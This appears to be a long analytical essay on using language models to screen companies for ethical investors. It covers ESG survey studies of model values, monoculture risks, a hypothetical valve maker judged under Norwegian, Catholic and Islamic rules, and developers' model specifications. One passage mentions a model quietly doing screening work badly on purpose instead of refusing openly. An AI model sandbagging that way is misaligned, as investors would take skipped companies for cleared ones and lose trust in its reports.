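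Companies can also buy help with this. Everything-PR's *The New Rules of AI-Readable Disclosures* (2026) advises them on drafting filings so that chatbots extract their claims and figures cleanly. A-Team Insight describes a tool that writes companies' answers to investors' ESG questionnaires, and *ESG Reporting Lifecycle Management with Large Language Models and AI Agents* (Hoang, Klymenko and colleagues, 2026) proposes using agents throughout the production of ESG reports. Much of this is harmless because clear figures also help human readers. But models may increasingly be grading text that other models wrote. If a model gives higher ratings to text that resembles its own, a company could gain by drafting its report with the model its investors use.

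Moral language is an especially poor guide to conduct. Peifer, Luo and Brockman (2025), in *Can Generative AI Help Stakeholders Identify Ethical Firms?*, tested whether a customised GPT-4 could recognise the language of care in corporate social responsibility reports. Care is one of the basic moral intuitions in moral foundations theory, a psychological account of how people make moral judgments. The model produced mixed results compared with human coders. Even a perfect score would be of limited use to an investor, because a company can write warmly about its workers without treating them well. The Norwegian Council on Ethics found the same gap between written guidelines and actual conditions when it visited factories.

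### Matching a rating agency

Researchers often test a model by comparing its scores with a rating agency's, because those are easy to obtain and cover thousands of companies. Yang and Chen did this for about 300 American companies. ChatGPT summarised what each company's report disclosed under five environmental standards, and a second program learned to predict the company's ESG score from the summary. The predictions correlated at 0.48 with the actual scores from the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), which now owns the rater formerly called Refinitiv.

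The prototype's correlation of 0.48 with LSEG's ratings sounds weak, but it is higher than the 0.38 between MSCI's ratings and those of Refinitiv, now part of LSEG, in the 2014 data that Berg and colleagues studied. The two figures cover different years and companies. Even if they were comparable, they would not show that a small prototype that read only environmental disclosures is a better rater than MSCI, because the prototype was trained to imitate LSEG and MSCI was not trying to. MSCI says that it does not align its ratings with its competitors' and presents its distinctive method as an advantage.

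Even scores from the same agency may correlate weakly. MSCI publishes both a weighted average score and an industry-adjusted version, and *Beyond Marginal Risk* found a correlation of only 0.20 between them for the same companies (0.48 by rank). A model that matched one score perfectly would therefore do poorly when tested against the other.

The problem has persisted since 2014. ICMA's *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products* (2026), a paper from an association of capital market firms, notes that correlations between providers are still typically low. *The Market for ESG Ratings*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that low correlations may not be bad, because raters that all cover the same ground produce less information between them. Similarly, a language model that exactly reproduced an agency's ratings would save the investor the subscription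 fee but provide no new information.

Agency ratings also often don't measure what an ethical investor wants to know. The asset manager Mirova cites the criticism that ESG ratings measure the risk to a company rather than its impact on the world, and reports that greenwashing incidents cluster in portfolios with very high scores. A model trained to imitate those scores would probably give the same companies high scores.

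Share prices are also a poor standard for ethics. Chin and colleagues found that companies with very negative ESG news lagged the market by an average of 0.08% the next day. This suggests that the model detected something investors cared about, but investors may care about a boardroom dispute and ignore an employer that confiscates its workers' passports.

### Courts, regulators and inspectors

A court judgment is a much better test of whether a model can find wrongdoing, because a court has examined the evidence and the company has had a chance to reply. Regulators' sanctions have some of the same advantages and are more common. To use either, an investor would give the model only documents from before the finding and check whether it flagged the company.

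An accuracy test is useful only if the model's training data doesn't include the outcome. A model trained on news of a company's conviction could flag the company from memory. Hiding the company's name helps little when the scandal is famous. The safest test cases are those that courts and regulators decided after the model's training data ended, but there may be only a handful of these for a new model.

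Official findings are also much better at revealing missed cases than false flags. If a court convicts Lorrin after the model found no problem, the model missed a case. But if the model flags Lorrin and no court ever acts, the flag may still be right, because Lorrin may operate in a country where keeping workers' passports is legal or never prosecuted. Many of the authorities that Sustain ESG Lab names as sources are American, British or European. A model could do very well on their records by finding pollution fines in Ohio, and still be poor at finding forced labour in Asia. News reports would not fill the gap because, as Mirova notes, the incident data favour English-language coverage of large European companies.

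Inspections can reveal cases the model missed, because inspectors can visit companies it cleared as well as those it flagged. An investor could draw a random sample from each group and send the same inspectors to both without telling them which companies the model had flagged. Visits are expensive, so the sample would be small, but even 30 visits to cleared companies would provide evidence on missed cases that no fund can get from its own files. The Council on Ethics is already doing something similar with its inspections of shoe manufacturers. Norges Bank could run its model on the same manufacturers before the inspectors report, and compare the results.

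None of these sources can settle how serious a breach must be before an investor should sell. A court applies the law and an inspector records what happens in the factory, but neither applies the fund's mandate. The best available standard for that judgment is what careful people decided when they applied the same rules to the same file. The Council's published recommendations would be ideal, but models have probably read them in training. Its assessments since November 2025 are unpublished, so Norges Bank has a growing set of reasoned human judgments that no public model should have seen.

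## What ten models believe about ESG

Li and Yu (2025), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the values that language models default to when a mandate doesn't specify any. They gave the models two surveys that other researchers had written for human investors. On average, the models gave greener answers than people and, according to Li and Yu, much more uniform ones. Li and Yu then looked for the same leaning among stock analysts who had begun to use such models. The finding of a greener average holds up in a weaker form, but the models' answers varied more than Li and Yu suggest, and the evidence about analysts is thin.

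### The two surveys

Edmans, Gosling and Jenter wrote one of the surveys for managers of active share funds around the world. It covers environmental and social (ES) performance and treats governance separately. The managers ranked ES performance against five other sources of a company's long-term value and rated how material eight ES issues were on a scale from 0 to 4. They also predicted how shares in good and poor ES performers would do, and said how much return they would let a company give up to improve its ES performance.

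The other survey, from *Four facts about ESG beliefs and investor portfolios* by Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, went to American clients of the fund company Vanguard. About 2,000 people answered in each of six rounds between 2021 and 2023. They predicted ten-year returns for the stock market and for an ESG portfolio, picked the best reason for ESG investing from a list, and said how concerned they were about climate change.

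Li and Yu put these questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. They mention ten models in the text but list twelve in the tables, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Each model answered every question 100 times, with the temperature at zero or a similar setting. In a short instruction, Li and Yu told the model to answer as either "an active equity portfolio manager" or an American retail investor, as if at the time of the original survey.

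### Greener on average

The first five rows of the table compare the models with fund managers, and the last three with Vanguard's clients.

| Question | People | Average of models | Range across models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of ES performance among six sources of value (1 = most important) | 5.01 | 4.63 | 3.99 to 6.00 | 5.23 |
| Materiality of eight ES issues (0 to 4) | 2.29 | 2.84 | 2.10 to 3.62 | 2.29 |
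| Expected share performance, good ES companies (−2 to +2) | 0.57 | 1.19 | 0.93 to 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected share performance, poor ES companies (−2 to +2) | −0.70 | −1.22 | −2.00 to −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Would accept some loss of return for better ES performance | 26% | 64% | 0 to 100% | 100% |
| Expected yearly return of ESG portfolio minus market (percentage points) | −1.93 | −0.20 | −0.75 to +0.50 | −0.39 |
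| Main reason for ESG investing is that it is right | 24% | 61% | 0 to 100% | 93% |
| Very or extremely concerned about climate change | 49% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A third of the fund managers would not give up any return for better ES performance, an answer no model ever gave. Nearly half of Vanguard's clients had no specific reason for ESG investing, and no model chose that answer either.

The leaning is much stronger on some issues than on others. The models rated greenhouse gas emissions at 3.41 on average, against the fund managers' 2.50, but rated the treatment of suppliers at 2.36, almost the same as the managers' 2.31. Li and Yu suggest that this reflects the training text, because news, scientific assessments and sustainability reports stress environmental damage. That is plausible, but they did not test it. For a fund that cares most about forced labour in supply chains, a green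 model may not be strict enough. Given a vague prompt, it could treat a cement maker's emissions as a more serious problem than a glove maker's supplier locking away its workers' passports.

Most of these questions are also about money. In the fund managers' survey, "material" means important to a company's long-term value, so a high score supports risk-based divestment rather than exclusion. The models differed most on the question about reasons for ESG investing, which comes closest to ethics.

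### Agreement within models, disagreement between them

Li and Yu call the models' views highly uniform. This is accurate for climate change, where every answer expressed high concern, and for share performance, where every model predicted that good ES companies would do better than poor ES companies. The fund managers were more divided, with 35% expecting good ES companies to do neither better nor worse than others and only 9% expecting them to do much better.

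The models split into three groups on how much return to give up. Five nearly always accepted a loss of 1 to 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a year. Two always accepted 11 to 50. The other five mostly or always answered that no sacrifice was necessary because there was no trade-off. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted the larger loss in all 100 runs, while its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered in all 100 that there was no trade-off. A fund that upgraded from one to the other would have changed its tool's apparent values.

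The average of 61% for "it is the right thing to do" is also misleading. Seven models gave this reason at least 93% of the time, and four never gave it, always choosing protection against climate risk instead. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 44%, was anywhere near the average.

*Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) also found differences between models. It tested their preferences among industry sectors when analysing investments, and found significant preferences in four models and none in two. Choosing a model is therefore a little like choosing an ESG rater, since either choice brings in somebody else's priorities.

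Some of the newer models in Li and Yu's sample showed hardly any green leaning when judging the importance of ES performance. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked it last of the six sources of value in every run. GPT-5 ranked it lower than the fund managers did, and its average materiality score equalled theirs. Li and Yu note that more advanced generations tend to lean less, but there are exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, rated the eight issues at 3.52, well above its predecessor's 2.81.

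### A hundred answers from one respondent

Li and Yu's 100 answers per model don't show that different models agree with each other. Getting the same answer from one fund manager 100 times in an afternoon wouldn't show that fund managers agree, either. The low temperature also removed most of what little variation there might have been in each model's answers. Li and Yu compare the spread among thousands of people with the spread among twelve models from five companies, and five of the twelve models are from OpenAI.

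People are fairly consistent too. Mirova, summarizing the survey by Giglio and colleagues, reports that differences between respondents explain far more of the variation in expected ESG returns than changes over time do. Because the human spread comes mostly from these lasting differences, asking one model the same question repeatedly could not reproduce it.

Repeating a question also reveals little about how the model would respond if something else changed. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) asked recent models what share of a household's investments should be in stocks. Repeating the same prompt moved the advice by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Changing only the household's answer to a question about risk moved it by 10.5 to 16.3 points.

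To check whether the roles had also shaped the answers, Li and Yu asked four older GPT models the same questions without assigning a role. The models ranked ES performance higher, at 3.60 instead of 4.53, and predicted that ESG portfolios would slightly beat the market. The role had evidently made these models answer more like human investors, so it cannot have created their leaning toward ESG.

Li and Yu did not include GPT-5 in the check, so its closeness to the fund managers could mean either that its default values are less green than its predecessors' or that it is better at playing a fund manager. Models can adapt their answers to an assigned role. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), a GPT model's average risk score rose from 11 when its role was a risk-averse investor to 39 when it was a risk-seeking one. If newer models are better at playing roles, their answers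 to surveys that assign one will increasingly reflect the role rather than the model's default values.

### Whether the answers are beliefs

Li and Yu call the patterns in the answers beliefs. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (Ontrup, Bush and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for caution. The study had five models rate statements about business ethics, 100 times each, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Llama 3.3 gave an average of 7.43 to "If the stockholders are unhappy, nothing else matters" and 9 to the statement that being ethical and socially responsible is the most important thing a firm can do. DeepSeek V3 also agreed with both.

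The two views contradict each other, so these two models may simply have tended to agree with whatever they read. The other three rejected the statement about stockholders, with averages from 1.81 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2.86 for Mistral. The models' answers to questions meant to measure the same attitude were also not very consistent with each other, so Ontrup and colleagues had to analyse single statements instead of combined scores. *Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future*, an earlier study by the same team (Bush, Aksoy and colleagues), found significant differences between the same five model families on sustainability.

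The evidence is more favourable to Li and Yu when models choose between investments instead of rating statements. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' choices were almost perfectly consistent, in that a model that preferred A to B and B to C almost always preferred A to C. Fine-tuning could also bring one model's risk tolerance close to a chosen target. Models can therefore have stable preferences, at least about risk and return, and developers can change them. For ethical screening, having a model judge company files that differ in one morally important fact would be more informative than asking it whether it cares about the climate.

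### A German survey of 31 models

The closest thing to a replication in 2026 is *Greener Than Humans?*, by Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues. They gave 31 models 17 questions from a German environmental survey that 2,552 people had answered in 2024. Some questions concern feelings, such as worry about the state of the environment, and others concern judgments, such as whether there are natural limits to growth. Nineteen models scored higher than the average German on both kinds, and four scored lower on both.

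This supports a green leaning but suggests it is moderate. Twenty-two of the 31 models were within one standard deviation of the German average, a range that Kunkel and colleagues equate with 68% of the population. Most models also put the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide at 50 to 200 euros, well below the 300 euros that the German Environment Agency uses.

Roles shifted the answers here too, and so did mentioning the user's job. When the prompt included a line such as "I am a CFO", Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers moved by an average of 1.93 points across two scales from 0 to 10, and GPT-5.2's moved by 0.74. If two analysts at the same fund describe their jobs differently before asking about a company, the values behind the answers they get may differ somewhat.

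Not all AI systems lean green. *The AI Proxy Advisor* (Bakker, Couvert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained on how share prices reacted to votes at American shareholder meetings. It recommended whichever result it predicted would be better for the share price, and it opposed environmental and social proposals more often than the two leading firms that advise shareholders on voting. This system is not a language model, and Bakker and colleagues chose its goal openly, whereas the user of a language model may never have decided whether to accept its leanings.

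The evidence therefore supports a modest version of one of Li and Yu's conclusions about values, that language models tend to give greener answers than the average person to general questions about the environment. How much greener depends on the model, the topic and the role. The evidence does not support the idea that models share a single ESG outlook. Newer models have replaced those that Li and Yu tested, and neither their survey nor the German one asked a model whether a particular company had breached a criterion.

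### Analysts who began using models

In their second study, Li and Yu test whether the models' leaning spreads to the people who use them. They collected 36,018 reports that stock analysts at 19 brokerage firms published in 2023 and 2024, and matched 32,516 of them to the analysts' buy and sell recommendations. They ran every report through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text a machine wrote.

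Pangram flagged 105 reports, or 0.3%, by 59 analysts. About 70% of the flagged reports discussed ESG, compared with 36% of the others. Li and Yu then compared each analyst's recommendations before and after their first flagged report. The average MSCI score of the companies the analysts recommended buying rose from 4.17 to 4.52.

Li and Yu also compared these analysts with others who covered the same companies. Their estimates imply that after the first flagged report, an analyst's recommendation for a company near the top of the sample's MSCI scores rose by about 0.1 on a five-point scale, relative to the other analysts' recommendations. For a company near the bottom, it fell by about 0.25. They emphasise the greater optimism about high-scoring companies, but their estimates imply a larger shift towards pessimism about low-scoring ones.

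Pangram flagged only 105 of the 32,516 reports, and this small number is a serious problem. Li and Yu chose Pangram because it works well even when limited to misclassifying at most 0.5% of human texts. At that rate, it could wrongly flag up to about 163 reports, more than it flagged in total. Its error rate may be much lower, but the figures don't rule out that people wrote most of the flagged reports.

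Random errors would only make an effect harder to find, but these errors may not be random. Sustainability sections are often formulaic, and a detector could easily misclassify formulaic prose as machine-written. It would then flag reports because they discussed ESG, which would explain why flagged reports discuss it twice as often.

Even perfect detection would not show whether using a model caused the interest in ESG. An analyst who has just taken over a group of companies with high ESG scores may need to write about sustainability for the first time and ask a chatbot for help. The interest in ESG would then have led to the use of the model. Li and Yu's comparison accounts for lasting differences between analysts and between companies, and for changes that affect everyone at once, but not for a change in one analyst's assignment. The detector also misses analysts who consult a model but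 write the text themselves, so some of the "before" recommendations probably came after an analyst had started using one.

A researcher could settle the question by giving a random half of a group of analysts access to a model and having all of them assess the same companies. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT could serve as a natural experiment. Researchers have already used the ban to study analysts' forecasts, and they could also check whether Italian analysts became less enthusiastic about high-ESG companies during the ban.

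Analysts can also influence models. *Fin-Bias* (2026) gave models fake analyst ratings and found that the models followed them about 30% of the time on average, with large differences between models. A screening model that reads analysts' reports may therefore adopt the analysts' opinions, including any that they first got from a model.

### When many investors use the same model

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on closely related ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the problem in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each user and still leave everyone worse off than independent, less precise judgments would, because it fails for all of them at once.

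Suppose ten funds own shares in the same innocent company, and each uses a model that wrongly flags 5% of innocent companies. If the models err independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one fund flags the company, but practically no chance that all ten do. If all ten funds use the same model with the same instructions and documents, there is a 5% chance that all of them flag it and a 95% chance that none does. The expected number of false flags is the same in both cases, but in the second they all come together. The company is hardly affected if one fund sells a 0.2% stake. If ten sell at once, the share price may fall, and the company loses the shareholders most likely to have asked for its side of the story.

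Because human raters disagree so much, a company that one rater judges unfairly has a reasonable chance of a fairer rating from the next. If funds replace those raters with a single model, the disagreement disappears, and investors could easily mistake the new agreement for accuracy.

Using different models is a limited safeguard because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guesses would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

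Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, almost every applicant would get an interview somewhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of them were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the 20% is not a rate of unfair rejection. When each firm could hire only one person, the firms did best with the latest models, although these shared more errors than a randomly chosen set. A fund should therefore not choose a worse model just to differ from other funds.

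Running the same model again is a poor substitute for a second opinion. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how closely the errors of identical models matched when they forecast the answers to 50 questions. The standard formula for the number of independent opinions that N correlated ones are worth is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It was about 0.68, so ten copies of a model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market made up of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy working alone.

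Some of this apparent monoculture may come from the way researchers measure it. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that two students who both fail the hardest question in an exam have not necessarily copied from each other. When they adjusted for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected. But they estimated difficulty from which questions the models got wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, this method treats the affected questions as hard and hides the monoculture. Jo and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

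The cause of the error makes no difference to a company that every fund has wrongly flagged, but it matters for the remedy. If the models err together because they learned from the same text, a fund could look for a model trained on different text. If they err because the newspaper article is ambiguous, another model will probably misread it too, and the fund needs better evidence, such as a visit to the factory.

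Nobody appears to have measured how often different investors' models flag the same companies. Funds write their own instructions and buy different data, which should reduce the overlap. But *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, predicts that even investors' in-house tools for deciding shareholder votes will rely on a few major models. The same could happen with screening tools. Letting the models search the web may not restore much variety. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice, three of the four models gave different clients more similar recommendations when they used web search.

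Missed cases are probably a greater danger than false flags. If ten funds receive the same false flag, staff at any of them might notice the mistake, and one phone call to the company could be enough, but a missed case gets no such review. If each fund's model misses a fifth of real offenders, the chance that all ten miss a particular one is about one in ten million when their errors are independent, but one in five when the funds share a model, instructions and documents.

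## One company under different investors' rules

Ostrey Valves, a hypothetical American company, has a total income of $1 billion a year. Of this, $945 million comes from valves for waterworks, $40 million from a gas valve used in American nuclear warheads, and $15 million from interest on bank deposits. Whether an investor may own shares in Ostrey depends on whose rules the investor follows.

The table applies four sets of rules: the Norwegian government's *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies from the Government Pension Fund* (2022), in force until November 2025; the exception that the Gjedrem committee proposed in October 2026; the 2003 investment guidelines of the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops; and the Islamic screen that MSCI (2024) uses for its share indices.

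| Rules | What decides the case | Verdict on Ostrey |
|---|---|---|
| Norway until November 2025 | Does it make "key components" of nuclear weapons? | Exclude, if the valve is "key" |
| Norway, proposed exception | Is it based in a recognised nuclear-weapon state allied with Norway? | May own |
| US Catholic bishops, 2003 | Does it mainly make weapons, or develop weapons that conflict with Catholic teaching on war? | Probably avoid |
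| MSCI's Islamic screen | Is it "directly active in" defence, or does over 5% of its income come from prohibited activities? Is its debt too high? | Exclude |

### Where each verdict comes from

The old Norwegian rule sets no minimum share of revenue, so it doesn't matter that the warhead valve brings in only 4% of Ostrey's income. The verdict depends on whether the valve is a "key" part. KLP, a Norwegian pension company, has a matching criterion, and its *Decision to exclude companies* quotes the Council on Ethics, which reasoned in 2015 that every component of a nuclear weapon presumably has some necessary function. Necessity therefore can't distinguish key parts from ordinary ones, since a warhead also needs its screws. A valve designed for warheads probably counts as key, but people who accept the rule still disagree about what qualifies. The Norwegian campaign paper *Argumentasjonsnotat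 Oljefondet* (2025) lists seven companies, including Rolls-Royce, RTX and Thales, as nuclear weapons companies that the fund still held.

Under the proposed exception, the same valve becomes acceptable because of where Ostrey is based. *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers*, by ICAN, which campaigns against these weapons, reports that Gjedrem defended the exception by saying it is "ethical to produce nuclear weapons" within the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An Indian company making an identical valve would still be excluded, because India has never joined the treaty.

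The exact wording of the exception will matter for some companies. The NHH Bulletin describes it as covering companies based in the allied nuclear-weapon states, while Tveitdal describes it as covering companies that produce nuclear weapons for those states. Airbus, which the fund excludes over nuclear weapons, has its registered seat in the Netherlands and its main offices in France. A model using Tveitdal's description would probably readmit Airbus, but one using the bulletin's would first have to determine where Airbus is based.

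Neither Norwegian rule applies while new exclusions are suspended. Under the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026), the Council would identify Ostrey only "for potential ownership activities", such as talks with the company.

The bishops' 2003 guidelines required the conference to avoid companies that mainly make weapons. Ostrey mainly serves waterworks, so that rule does not exclude it. But the guidelines also covered companies that develop weapons at odds with Catholic teaching on war, such as first-strike nuclear weapons and indiscriminate weapons of mass destruction. That rule probably does exclude Ostrey, if supplying a valve counts as developing the weapon. Catholic teaching has also changed. In 1983 the American bishops accepted nuclear deterrence under strict conditions, but in 2019 Pope Francis called even the possession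 of nuclear weapons immoral. The bishops revised their investment guidelines in 2021. The meaning of a mandate that refers to "Catholic teaching" can change without anyone editing it, so the investor has to tell the model which texts to apply.

MSCI's list of prohibited activities includes military equipment and parts of every kind, along with alcohol, pork, gambling, hotels, music and conventional banking. If "directly active" means any production at all, Ostrey fails at once. If the 5% limit also applies to producers, its 4% from warheads would pass, except that MSCI counts interest as well:

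(40 + 15) / 1,000 = 5.5%

On this more lenient reading, Ostrey fails only because of the interest on its bank deposits.

The debt test can depend on a company's history. Suppose Ostrey has debts of $640 million and assets of $2 billion, a ratio of 32%. MSCI allows up to 33.33% for a company already in the index but only 30% for one joining it, which limits how often companies move in and out. MSCI also runs a parallel series that divides debt by the company's average market value over three years. If that average were $3.2 billion, the ratio would be 20% and Ostrey would pass. *Beyond Binary Screens* (2025) criticises such pass-or-fail tests as extremely coarse and proposes a continuous index instead.

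Investors who own a company that passes the screen must still give part of each dividend to charity, in proportion to the company's income from interest and prohibited activities. The Norwegian rules have no such compromise between owning a company and excluding it.

Rules that agree about a company can also stop agreeing when the facts change. If Ostrey sold its warhead business, the old Norwegian rule and the bishops' guidelines would both allow an investor to own it. Its interest income would be less than 2% of the total, well within MSCI's limit, but if its debt ratio stayed at 32%, it would still have too much debt to join MSCI's main Islamic index. A model that had learned only that religious investors and Norway avoid nuclear weapons would get this case wrong.

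### Penalties for excluding companies

Some governments penalise investors for excluding companies. In 2021 Texas passed Senate Bill 13, which required the state's pension and school funds to sell their shares in financial firms that boycott energy companies and restricted public contracts with those firms. In 2024 the fund that supports Texas schools cited this law when it announced that it would withdraw about $8.5 billion from the asset manager BlackRock.

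The Texas law did not protect weapons makers, so an asset manager could drop Ostrey without consequences there. It counted a refusal to deal with a fossil fuel company as a boycott only if the refusal lacked an "ordinary business purpose". A manager who excluded coal companies on moral grounds, as Norway's rules allow, therefore risked losing Texan clients, while one who sold the same shares for fear of losses had a defence. Because the difference between exclusion and risk-based divestment can have legal consequences, a model's written reasons for a verdict could become evidence of the investor's motive.

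In Oklahoma, a retired public employee sued over a similar law, arguing that the state had to run the pension fund for its members' benefit and not to support the oil industry. A judge blocked the law in 2024. Norway's fund also faces conflicting expectations. Ida Wolden Bache, the governor of Norges Bank, sees a growing gap between what people in Norway and people abroad expect of responsible investors, according to Reuters' *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad* (2026).

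A model asked only whether Ostrey is an ethical investment therefore can't give a neutral verdict. This is true even if morality isn't a matter of taste. A good enough argument might show that the pope is right about nuclear weapons and Gjedrem is wrong, but someone who bought an Islamic fund would still be entitled to have the manager follow its rules. Keeping Ostrey in the portfolio isn't neutral either, since that is the verdict under one of the four sets of rules. The investor has to choose which rules apply and state them in the mandate.

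### What developers tell their models

Developers of language models publish rules on how far a model should follow a customer's instructions. In the January 2026 version of its rules, which it calls a constitution, Anthropic tells its Claude models to treat a business customer much like a fairly trusted employer. Claude should follow an instruction that plausibly has a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one, but be more careful the more harm the instruction could do. On contested political and moral questions, Claude should by default present the different views fairly and not volunteer its own. Business customers can adjust such defaults.

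Two funds could therefore give Claude opposite rules about Ostrey, and Claude should normally follow each fund's rule when screening for that fund. Anthropic forbids Claude to help anyone build nuclear weapons, whatever the instructions, but that ban doesn't cover deciding whether a fund may own shares in Ostrey. Claude may refuse an instruction it judges seriously unethical, but Anthropic wants it to refuse openly rather than do the work badly on purpose. This matters for screening because a fund could easily mistake a company the model quietly skipped for one it cleared.

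OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by authority. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by the business customer's instructions, the individual user's instructions, and finally the model's adjustable defaults. Unless instructed otherwise, the model should explain the laws, social norms and cultural views that bear on a moral question, acknowledge serious disagreement, and avoid presenting a subjective judgment as definitive. It should still make clear when a position, such as support for human rights violations, contradicts well-established values. For Ostrey, these defaults would probably produce a balanced essay about nuclear deterrence, which doesn't give an investor the yes or no they need.

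So both companies largely let the investor choose the rules in a case like Ostrey. But these documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and only experiments can show whether the models behave that way.

### How far instructions change a model's values

Written instructions shift a model's priorities but do not fully replace them. In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2025) created situations in which two values conflict, such as protecting people from harm and respecting their autonomy, and recorded which value each model's replies favoured. Adding a detailed ranking of the values to the instructions improved the match between the models' behaviour and the ranking by 14%, which the researchers describe as moderate success.

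A model may also be easier to steer in one direction than in the other. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) used prompts to push models towards and away from a range of attitudes. Many of the models had limited steerability, partly because they already leaned one way and partly because they moved more readily in some directions than in others. If the same is true for weapons, a model that leans against them might apply the bishops' guidelines faithfully but the proposed Norwegian exception only some of the time. An investor who checked only its verdicts under the bishops' guidelines would not notice the problem.

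Models can also stick to an investment judgment despite contrary evidence. *Your AI, Not Your View*, the 2025 study that found preferences among industry sectors, first gave models balanced arguments for buying and selling shares, so that a consistent choice would reveal a preference. It then added more and more evidence against the preferred choice, and the models often kept to their original judgment. The study concerned financial decisions, and newer models may respond better to evidence, but an ethical screen could fail in the same way. A model trained on thousands of articles that present a company as respectable might give too little weight to one report of forced labour.

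More detailed rules help only up to a point. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced models to choose between values that developers want them to respect. Twelve leading models differed significantly on over 70,000 of them. Strong disagreement often pointed to a problem in the developers' rules, such as a contradiction or a gap. Most investors' mandates are much shorter than these rules, so they probably leave models even more to fill in.

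Investors should therefore expect the specific parts of a mandate to override a model's default values most reliably. An investor can check this by giving the model Ostrey's file twice, once with the old Norwegian rule and once with the proposed exception. If the verdict stays the same, the model is not applying the rule. The investor can then test harder cases, such as a company that makes parts for both warheads and civilian rockets.

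### Rewriting "serious human rights violations"

Norway's human rights criterion covered "serious or systematic human rights violations". The Council on Ethics has applied this phrase to conditions in asylum centres, forced relocations, violence against local communities and the misuse of digital technology. The council worked on about 70 human rights cases in 2025 and recommended exclusion in three. The phrase is so broad that a model screening thousands of companies needs more guidance, although a committee that spends months on a case can work with it.

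The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Stoltenberg wants to use for the fund's 2027 framework, define the severity of a harm by how grave it is, how many people it affects, and whether anyone can put it right. The instruction below starts from these criteria, but its numbers are only examples.

| Part | Instruction to the model | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Look for forced labour, hazardous child labour, killings or serious violence, forced relocation, and the use of Indigenous peoples' land without their free, prior and informed consent. Forced labour is work that people do under threat of a penalty and have not freely agreed to do. | Whether a practice amounts to a threat, and whether consent was free |
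| Threshold | Treat a violation as serious if it caused death, lasting injury or loss of freedom, or affected at least 50 people. Include violations by subsidiaries, and by contractors who work on the company's sites or under its brand. | Whether 50 is the right number, and how closely other suppliers are connected |
| Standard of evidence | Require a finding by a court, regulator or UN body, or two independent sources that give places and dates. Count copies of one news story as one source. Record the company's reply. | Whether a source is credible and independent |
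| Date | Use the rules in force on the day of the check. Include violations that are continuing or that ended less than two years ago. Record the date of every source. | Whether a company has really reformed |
| When unsure | Answer "breach", "no breach found", "no information" or "uncertain". For "uncertain", name the missing fact and send the file to staff. | What staff should do next |

Suppose again that Lorrin Gloves returned its workers' passports a week after the newspaper article. If the workers could not leave without their passports, they lost their freedom, which makes the violation serious. The violation also ended less than two years ago. But the model's only source is one newspaper, so it should return "uncertain" and request a second source. Staff would then see the file.

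The broad phrase left a model to decide whether Lorrin is responsible when a recruitment agency holds the passports of people who work in Lorrin's factory. The instruction also settles that question, and the same clause covers the delivery platforms in the Gulf and their agency couriers.

However, the more precise instruction in the table tells a model to look for violations that have already occurred, so the model could miss risks of future harm. In 2025 the Council recommended excluding a company over such a risk, because mining in an Indonesian rainforest could endanger Indigenous people who live in voluntary isolation. Contact with outsiders could expose them to diseases to which they have no immunity. The investor could add a clause about planned operations that would cause severe and irreversible harm, but somebody would then have to judge how likely the harm is.

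The evidence rule could also fail where it matters most, in countries without a free press, because two independent sources may never appear there. For those countries, the investor could have the model send staff every file with one credible source, and accept the extra work. Similarly, at a later stage, the old Norwegian guidelines allowed Norges Bank to place a company under observation when it was uncertain whether there were grounds for exclusion.

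Nobody can derive the number 50 from the idea of human rights, and a violation affecting 49 people is hardly less serious. But writing the number down lets beneficiaries see it and object to it. A model given only the word "serious" would also apply some threshold, but beneficiaries would not know what it was.

### Who may authorise the values

Somebody has authorised each of the rules that real investors follow. According to the Norwegian government, the finance ministry manages the oil fund on behalf of the Norwegian people, parliament endorses all important decisions on the fund's investment strategy, and Norges Bank works under a mandate from the ministry. Norwegians who disagree with parliament can vote for other parties. A committee of Sharia scholars approved MSCI's Islamic screen, and savers who disagree with the scholars can choose another fund.

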